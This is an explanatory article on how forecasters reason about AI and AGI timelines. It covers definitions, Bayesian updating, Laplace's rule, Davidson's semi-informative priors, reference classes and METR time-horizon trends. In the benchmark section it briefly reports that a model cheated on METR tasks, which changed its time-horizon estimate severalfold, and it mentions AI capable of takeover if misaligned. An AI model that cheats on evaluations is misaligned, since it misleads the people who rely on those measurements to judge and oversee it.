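# Reasoning under incomplete evidence in AI forecasting

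## What AI forecasts predict and what evidence they rest on

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach stated levels of ability and what will follow. Much of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some forecasters survey AI researchers. Others combine probabilities posted by large numbers of people on websites such as Metaculus, build models from the growth in computing power, or extend trends in test scores. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed these methods for the research organisation RAND and found that estimates from all of them had moved earlier. The central estimate on Metaculus, which uses a fairly undemanding definition of AGI, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

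These forecasters cannot observe the event they are trying to predict, so they reason from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), trends, company statements and each other's opinions. They are also often predicting the dates of different events.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues separate three things that a forecast date might refer to. A capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that built that system. Deployment comes when companies have put that capability into products and workflows that many people use. Social change begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security are large enough to measure.

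The gaps between a new capability, its adoption and its economic effects can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may well move faster, since software spreads through the internet (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system could help deploy itself. Still, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

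A forecaster can give one date for when AI will be able to do certain jobs and another for when it will actually do them. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2034. He separately estimates a "diffusion gap" between that point and the time when AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 50 percent chance that the gap is under ten years. Adding medians is only approximate, but his estimates put AGI at about 2034 and AI doing half of those jobs in about the mid-2040s.

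Not every disagreement can be resolved this way. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI developer Anthropic with the American public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. In both groups, the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was very similar in strength. So the two groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect employment. Anthropic was surveying its own employees, which is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts, but less of a reason to doubt the finding about where they and the public disagree.

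Some forecasters now ask about AGI's arrival and AI's impact separately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, one panel gave dates for AGI and also judged AI's impact on society by 2040. According to *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a question should also make clear whether the answer assumes that no catastrophe comes first, whether it concerns when something happens or when it becomes feasible, and whether respondents are giving their own impression or a view that already accounts for what others think.

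### Definitions of AGI

Two decades ago a survey of the technical literature had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Forecasters mostly use a handful of them, or of neighbouring terms:

- OpenAI's founding charter speaks of systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the definition at the start of this section.
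- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor, in the same survey, exists once people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Top-human-expert-dominating AI matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which leaves out physical work.
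- Hendrycks and colleagues, whose 2025 definition Sarma and colleagues describe, count a system as AGI when it matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult; on their tests GPT-5 scored 57 percent.
- Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so this term belongs with social change rather than capability.
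- The Automated Coder, a narrower target in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) don't always predict the same event. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median forecaster expected it in 2030. The newest round of Grace and colleagues' survey, with answers from December 2024, gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Some of the twelve-year difference may arise because the first definition covers only cognitive tasks. Some may also arise because the first group took part in a forecasting exercise, while the second was made up of people who had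 published at AI conferences. We can't tell from the two dates alone how much each cause contributes.

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116; in the newest round, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, and that the framing of the questions may be part of it. The survey's wording conflicts with another possible explanation, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Sarma and colleagues make this claim in a text that language models largely drafted, but both survey questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

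### Timelines as distributions

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone arrives. Suppose a forecaster holds the following view (the numbers are invented):

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 20% | 30% |
| 2030 | 10% | 40% |
| 2031 | 8% | 48% |
| 2032 | 7% | 55% |
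| 2033–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029, but the forecaster sees a 70 percent chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median, the date with half the probability before it, is 2032. Timelines often have this lopsided shape because a future event cannot happen earlier than today but could happen any number of years from now.

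If 2029 ends without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, she removes the 30 percent probability she had assigned to dates through 2029 and scales the remaining 70 percent up to 100. Her median then moves from 2032 to 2036, assuming she spreads the 25 percent for 2033–2040 evenly. The shift comes only from ruling out two years, though a reader might mistake it for a loss of faith in AI progress.

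In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses the AI timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval (leaving out 10 percent at each end) runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, with an interval from 3 to 100 years, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and to double the rate of scientific and technological progress.

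Ord suspects that much disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. On his distribution, one person can correctly stress that the world could change within a few years, because that would matter so much if true, while another can correctly stress that ten or twenty years is more likely.

### Updating on evidence

A forecaster who meets new evidence needs some rule for how far to move. Call the probability before the evidence the prior, and the probability after it the posterior. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

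posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A forecaster might start with a 30 percent prior that some AI system will complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028. The prior odds are 30 to 70, or 3/7. Then a developer's new model completes a week-long project, a result the forecaster thinks is three times as probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are 3/7 × 3 = 9/7, and the probability is 9/(9 + 7), about 56 percent.

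Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 situations like this one, the claim would be true in 30 and false in 70. The result would turn up in 18 of the 30 (60 percent) and 14 of the 70 (20 percent). The claim would therefore be true in 18 of the 32 situations with the result, or 56 percent.

The second of those percentages is harder to estimate, because a forecaster who sees that a result fits a claim can easily forget to ask how often it would have occurred if the claim were false. If the developer would have had the same success to announce 60 percent of the time whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and the forecaster should stay at 30 percent. A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 would raise her estimate from 56 to 79 percent, but only if, given the first piece, it is still three times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false. The same model's score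 on a near copy of the first test would add very little.

The rule also moves probability only among possibilities that the forecaster has thought of, a limit that a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety raises in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. It does little good if the true possibility is missing or starts with almost no probability. For example, observers of AI generally failed to predict the rise of large language models, and the rule could not have helped a forecaster who had never considered them.

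### Incomplete, indirect and unreliable evidence

Evidence is incomplete when facts that bear on the question are missing. Sarma and colleagues think the leading indicator most relevant to a rapid gain in capability is the share of research at leading AI companies that AI systems already carry out. The companies are best placed to track this, but competition gives them reasons not to disclose what they find, so an outsider can reason carefully and still lack the figure.

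Evidence is indirect when the forecaster observes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that cannot be measured. For example, the research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. In December 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5. Even if that estimate is exactly right, it does not show how the model would do at work unlike METR's software tasks. To predict that, the forecaster needs an argument that connects those tasks to the rest of the economy.

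Evidence is unreliable when the measurement or report may be wrong. In January 2026, a social network called Moltbook drew wide attention because more than a million AI agents appeared to be running their own society there. Security researchers then found exposed databases and activity that humans had largely directed, so the posts were unreliable evidence of what agents do when left alone.

One piece of evidence can have more than one of these defects. A benchmark score is always indirect evidence about AGI, and it is also unreliable if the test questions leaked into the model's training data. Researchers have found such leaks across widely used tests.

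When a test may be unreliable, the likelihood ratio of its result moves closer to 1. In the week-long project example, suppose there is an even chance that the test was faulty, and that a faulty test would show the model succeeding 40 percent of the time whether or not the claim was true. The result now has a probability of 50 percent if the claim is true (halfway between 60 and 40) and 30 percent if it is false (halfway between 20 and 40). The ratio drops from 3 to 5/3, and the posterior drops from 56 percent to about 42 percent.

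### Resolution and calibration

Weather forecasters also have imperfect evidence, but they can check their predictions the next day, hundreds of times a year. Election forecasters can check theirs less often, but they have fixed dates, polls and a long record of earlier elections. AGI forecasters are predicting an event that will happen once or not at all, and they may wait decades to find out whether they were right.

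Forecasters practise on shorter-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, which only partly resemble questions about AGI. In the AI Futures Project's survey for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Accuracy on benchmarks did not carry over to revenue even within a single year, so it is hard to be confident that it carries over to AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* raises a similar doubt about forecasters selected for skill on current events.

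Forecasters may even learn the wrong lesson from short-term practice. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for questions about next month but possibly a terrible one for questions about AGI. *Hurdles* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance of happening. If that is the chance each year, twenty years will pass without a catastrophe about two times in three, and in all those cases a forecaster who said "zero" every year will have a better record than one who said 2 percent.

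Even a short question needs a resolution, a ruling under criteria written in advance on whether the event happened. This is easy for rain but harder for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent of the 103 AI researchers polled by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI roughly as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Though small, the poll shows that researchers given the same definition disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, which hikers can sensibly plan for from below even though they will not be able to name the step at which they entered it. Resolving a forecasting question about AGI, unlike planning for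 it, requires identifying when it arrived.

Precise criteria can be hard to apply, and they can narrow the event being forecast. The Samotsvety forecasters defined a "leading lab" as any lab that had, in the previous two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. Applying this definition requires good records of training runs, which may not be available in future. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms need targets they can verify, so they use narrower and easier ones than the broad idea of AGI, and that this probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys.

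Once enough questions have resolved, researchers can check a forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 70 percent to each of 100 events should see about 70 of them happen. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative, for example by answering "50 percent" to 100 questions, half of which turn out yes. This is one reason forecasters also use scoring rules. A single outcome is not enough to judge calibration. If AGI arrives in 2031, that alone would not show whether someone who gave it a 30 percent chance by then was badly calibrated. Metaculus has a strong calibration record across its resolved questions. This is good evidence about the kind of questions that resolve, but questions about AGI may not be of that kind.

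## Base rates and reference classes for unprecedented events

A forecaster needs a prior before weighing evidence about AGI. For common events, she can use the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past. But nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where histories of AI research usually begin. Dividing successes by years of effort gives a rate of zero, which can't be right. By the same method, a surgeon who had performed a new operation three times without a patient dying would conclude that the operation carried no risk of death.

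### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. His answer also works for an event that has never happened. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and begin by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each failure makes the high values less credible. After n failures, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under those weights (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

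∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

It is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the n real trials, so that one of n + 2 trials succeeded.

To look m trials ahead, multiply the chances of failing each time:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if an event has not happened in n years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). After 70 years without AGI, this gives 1/72, or 1.4 percent, for the next year and 10/81, or 12.3 percent, for the next ten. By the same formula, AGI has an even chance of arriving within 71 years.

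The figure of 70 failures depends on what AGI means. If AGI must do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, every year so far counts as a failure, because no system yet does so. The same is true under the definition in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), which requires one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Some researchers in the Cybernews poll think AGI already exists. On their view there has been a success, so a formula for events that have never happened does not apply.

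### Faults in the rule

In his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson objects most strongly to what Laplace's rule implies about AGI in 1956. With no failures yet, the rule gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. Anyone in 1956 who knew how long ambitious research projects take would have given much lower figures. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson adds that the rule would have given the Gherkin, a London office tower, a 50 percent chance of collapsing in the year after it was built.

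The error shrinks as failures accumulate, but someone who starts out far too optimistic about AGI will still be too optimistic after 70 failures. Laplace's rule is safer when an event's long absence is the main reason to doubt that it will happen soon. Davidson thinks this is roughly true of the end of Christianity, which has lasted 2,000 years.

Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91 to 99 percent. The unit matters much less after 70 years (840 months) without AGI, when the chance for the next ten years is 12.5 percent with monthly trials and 12.3 percent with yearly trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this dependence. If an event has not happened in n years, its chance of happening in the next m years is m/(n + m) under their version,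 which is also 12.5 percent here.

Another fault of the rule is that it gives zero probability to AGI never arriving, because m/(n + m + 1) approaches 1 as m grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2023) discusses Haldane's remedy, which was to set aside some prior probability for the possibility that a pattern never breaks.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

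Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lowers the chance that the first trial succeeds, called the first-trial probability, from 50 percent. If this probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

Tom Davidson calls his prior over AGI timelines semi-informative because it uses a little information and leaves out a great deal. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI each year and that AGI does not yet exist. She may use what she knows about research projects in general, but she does not know that language models exist.

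Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300 per year, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. In 1956, the central value would have meant a 25 percent chance of AGI within a century and a 50 percent chance within 299 years. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2 percent. Laplace's rule gives 20 percent for the same period.

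Most of that caution comes from the first-trial probability. The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, since someone who expected AGI to take centuries should not be very surprised that it did not arrive in 64 years. Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence for a very low probability. Even when Davidson counts each failure double, the 4.2 percent falls only to 3.6 percent.

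Failures before the start date reveal little about the chance of success after it. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy roughly the computing power of a brain, raises the estimate from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, lowers it to 0.2 percent, but this gives a year in ancient Egypt the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights years by their technological progress, the estimate is 3.1 percent.

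One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide from the research group Epoch AI, objects in a comment that the first trial is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Davidson can answer that 1/300 is shorthand for a distribution over how long AGI will take. A forecaster can ignore the trials and ask whether a 25 percent chance of AGI within a century was reasonable in 1956.

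A more practical worry is that real research builds on itself, so success was much less likely in 1957 than in 1987. Davidson tests this by assuming that AGI requires several separate achievements, while keeping the chance of success within the first century the same. His estimate rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because probability shifts from the early years to later ones.

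### Years, researchers and computing power

If progress depends on how much research people do, a year in which many people work on AI should count for more than a year in which few do. Davidson therefore tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI, instead of as a calendar year. He takes 4.3 percent a year as typical growth for a research field and estimates about 11 percent for AI, so AI goes through about two and a half trials for each one in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 failed trials and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 more trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8 percent.

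Faster growth raises the estimate even though it also adds past failures. When the first-trial probability is low, the extra failures lower the estimate only slightly, and the extra chances of success raise it by more.

In another version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. This requires guessing how computing power compares with research effort. Davidson mostly treats five doublings of computing power as worth one doubling of total research, partly because better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. He also had to guess what the largest training run would cost by 2036 and tried $100 million and $100 billion. Even in 2021 he called the lower figure conservative. Anyone using this version now would need to replace both figures with current spending and a new projection.

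His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate almost quadruples from the top row to the bottom, though the change in what counts as a trial doesn't account for all of the increase. The central and high figures for computing power also give half the weight to a late start date, on the theory that AGI was out of reach until developers could afford about as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks.

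Davidson gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30 percent and reserves 10 percent for AGI being impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failures so far, he gets about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and about 20 percent by 2100. He also calculated that his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, and the lower figure is the better one to use now.

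### The reference class problem

Any first-trial probability comes from comparing AGI with something else, and AGI resembles many things. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that an event can be classified in several ways and that its probability can change with the classification. For example, a sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of smokers and marathon runners, which have different death rates. Hájek argues that this problem affects those who define probability as a degree of belief, although people usually associate it with defining probability as frequency.

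Davidson drew on several classes. The last column below applies his formula, with yearly trials, to the ten years after 2026.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Ambitious research goals, conservative reading | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious research goals, lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.3% |
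| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson finds ambitious research goals the most informative reference class. He lists 11 cases in which scientists reached such a goal, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list includes only successes, it makes success look likely, and he tries to correct for this with a conservative reading. His reviewers suggested a very different list of ambitions, including immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, though he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

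General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, spread through most of the economy. A list of them can show how often such technologies appear, but not how often attempts to develop them succeed, because it omits the failures. Davidson does a similar calculation for technologies that transform work and society. He assumes there have been two, spreads them over history in proportion to technological progress, and concludes that the yearly chance of developing AGI should be below 1/130. Counting four would raise the limit to about 1/65, and reasonable people could disagree about whether electricity belongs on the list.

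Predicted dates for human-level AI have tended to move further into the future. The failed predictions are better evidence about how far to trust people who name dates than about when AGI will arrive. A failed prediction of AGI by 1990 is mostly evidence that AGI had not arrived by 1990, and the 70 failures already include that, so a forecaster who lowers her estimate for both reasons counts the same fact twice.

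If AGI would speed up economic growth, the history of growth is also relevant, but the forecast depends on how much of that history one includes. Income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, which counts against a sudden acceleration. But many models fitted to world output over a much longer period predict that growth will speed up considerably this century.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that the problem becomes easier when statisticians make predictions about many individuals at once. Their argument is little help in forecasting AGI, which is a single event.

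### The outside view and its critics

Forecasters who start from a reference class are taking the outside view, which means estimating from the record of similar cases. Those who take the inside view estimate from the particulars and causes of the case itself. A team writing a school curriculum can take the inside view by adding up the time each remaining task should need, or the outside view by asking how long earlier teams took. The sum leaves out unforeseen delays, which the earlier teams' times include. Likewise, a researcher who lists the remaining obstacles to AGI will miss any that nobody has yet encountered.

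The outside view is useful if it beats the reasoning it replaces, even if it isn't very reliable. Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on forecasting tournaments suggests that it often does, even though tournament forecasters also have many reference classes to choose from. But most tournament questions are about events with closer precedents than AGI has.

Critics reply that people choose the class to suit their conclusion. One person compares AGI with turning lead into gold and another compares it with powered flight, a kind of dispute forecasters call "reference class tennis". AGI may also differ from every member of a class more than the members differ from one another, and some critics deny that any suitable class exists. Kokotajlo, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that people now apply the term to so many kinds of reasoning that they should drop it and name the method they are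 using. This is good advice, because readers are more likely to question the choice of class when a forecaster writes "I compared AGI with 11 past research projects" than when she writes "the outside view says AGI is far off", which sounds like a finding.

A forecaster can also weight several reference classes. Suppose that in 1956 she gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Under these, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 was about 12, 61 and 94 percent respectively. Updating on those 64 years without AGI changes the weights to about 7, 36 and 56 percent. Her probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if she had left the weights equal.

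The most optimistic class loses most of its influence here without anyone having to exclude it. The failures are much weaker evidence for choosing between 1/100 and 1/1000, so a forecaster can still tilt the result through her initial weights. Davidson chose his weights by intuition, and says people could reasonably differ from his first-trial probabilities by a factor of three or more. But these choices are explicit, so others can change them and see how much the result changes.

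### When specific evidence should outweigh the prior

If Apple has already announced the release date of the next iPhone, there is no reason to estimate that date from the history of consumer electronics. Davidson describes two less extreme cases in which his kind of prior becomes less useful. One is when people can measure both their progress and its rate, as engineers could with the number of transistors on a chip. The other is when an event would have clear precursors, as building a large civilisation on Mars would.

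Evidence about the abilities of current AI systems can also lower a forecaster's estimate. In 2021, Davidson thought his prior probability of AGI was too high for the next few years, because the best AI systems were still far from matching people at tasks such as running a company or conducting research. Someone who knew only that AGI did not yet exist could not have made that correction.

Under the odds form of the updating rule, a forecaster who starts from Davidson's 4.6 percent needs specific evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 21 to reach an even chance of AGI by 2036. Three pieces of evidence, each 2.75 times as probable if AGI is coming by then as if it is not, would be enough, provided each remains that informative given the others. A forecaster who starts from Laplace's 12.3 percent needs a ratio of only about 7.

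If AI systems had taken over most kinds of office work and were improving steadily at the rest, that would be far more probable in a world about to reach AGI than in one where AGI was fifty years away. The likelihood ratio would be so large that the choice between a prior of 1/100 and 1/1000 in 1956 would hardly matter. A rising score on one benchmark is much weaker evidence, because scores could also rise for years without AGI being close. A forecaster whose prior treats each increase in computing power as a trial has already counted that growth, and should update only on what the extra computing power has enabled AI systems to do.

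## Inferring general ability from benchmarks and trends

Much of the specific evidence that could move a forecaster away from her prior comes from benchmarks. Forecasters use a test score as a proxy for general ability, extend its trend, and estimate when it will reach a level they associate with AGI. This inference assumes that the score correctly measures performance on the test, that its trend will continue, and that it tracks general ability.

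Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that the scores are right, a 60 percent chance that the trend then continues, and a 50 percent chance that the score then tracks the ability she cares about (the numbers are invented). The chance that all three steps hold is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24 percent. Her probability for the conclusion should be higher, because AGI could arrive by the predicted date even if this argument fails. If she gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by then when the argument fails, her overall probability is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.2, or about 39 percent.

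### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely discussed trend of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. In one task that takes about an hour, the person works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. The longest take up to 30 hours.

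METR timed skilled professionals as they attempted most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

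chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the length of the task, and the researchers choose the h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls with length. If β is 0.86, a model with a ten-hour horizon will succeed at 80 percent of two-hour tasks, 36 percent of 20-hour tasks and 12 percent of 100-hour tasks, so an employer could not count on it to finish a day's work. This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

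The 50 percent horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Errors in the measurement

METR does not have a human completion time for every task. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that an expert supplied the length for 29 percent of the suite's 228 tasks, because METR had no valid times from its testers.

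Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect models' time horizons much more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in these estimates could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while no version of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. This could have happened if METR gave harder tasks to better testers, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

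*The latest AI scaling graph* raises another objection, that the time a person needs is the wrong measure of a task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested the connection between time and difficulty by estimating how hard each task was for AI from the results of 26 models. Longer tasks were harder overall, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold gain from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than a tenfold gain from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of this flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1 in December 2024, with about 40. Some of the growth in those years may reflect the use of human time as the scale more than improvement in the models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

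METR's time-horizon estimates are least precise for the best models. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for this model came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

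Cheating also makes time horizons harder to estimate. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. Even at one doubling every 89 days, the fastest rate METR had estimated by then, that gap represents more than a year of progress.

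Other benchmarks also have faults. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 of the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. Of these, at least 59 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A model could therefore fail despite writing correct code, or pass because it remembered the published solution. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, after errors turned up in 42 percent of the problems.

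A score also depends on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. On the same day it scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both scores are legitimate, because the first allows a fair comparison with other models and the second shows what Astra can do with tools that suit it. But a forecaster who compared an older model's standard score with Astra's 99.9 percent would count the roughly 37 points gained from software as improvement in the model.

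### Saturation and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum. After that, it can't show which of them is best or how fast they are improving. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

Kwa and colleagues note that researchers writing harder tests often select questions that current models get wrong, so scores start low. Part of the steep rise that follows may occur only because newer models don't share the particular weaknesses of the models used to choose the questions.

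The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores at once. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks, either directly or through a chain of overlapping ones. When models saturate one benchmark, Epoch AI can extend the index with harder ones.

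Nguyen and Fithian observe that the ECI is harder to interpret than a number of hours. A gain of ten points does not correspond to any particular kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb for converting between the two measures. Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80 percent time horizon came with a gain of about five ECI points.

### Extending the trend

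Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. To estimate when AI will manage longer projects, a forecaster needs a target length and a doubling time. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. Possible targets are 167, 2,000 and 20,000 hours, or roughly a month, a year and ten years of one person's full-time work.

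Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, because 12 × 2³·⁸ is about 167. At 89 days per doubling, that is 338 days. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | Time at 89 days per doubling | Time at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.8 | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 2,000 hours | 7.4 | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 20,000 hours | 10.7 | 2.6 years | 5.7 years |

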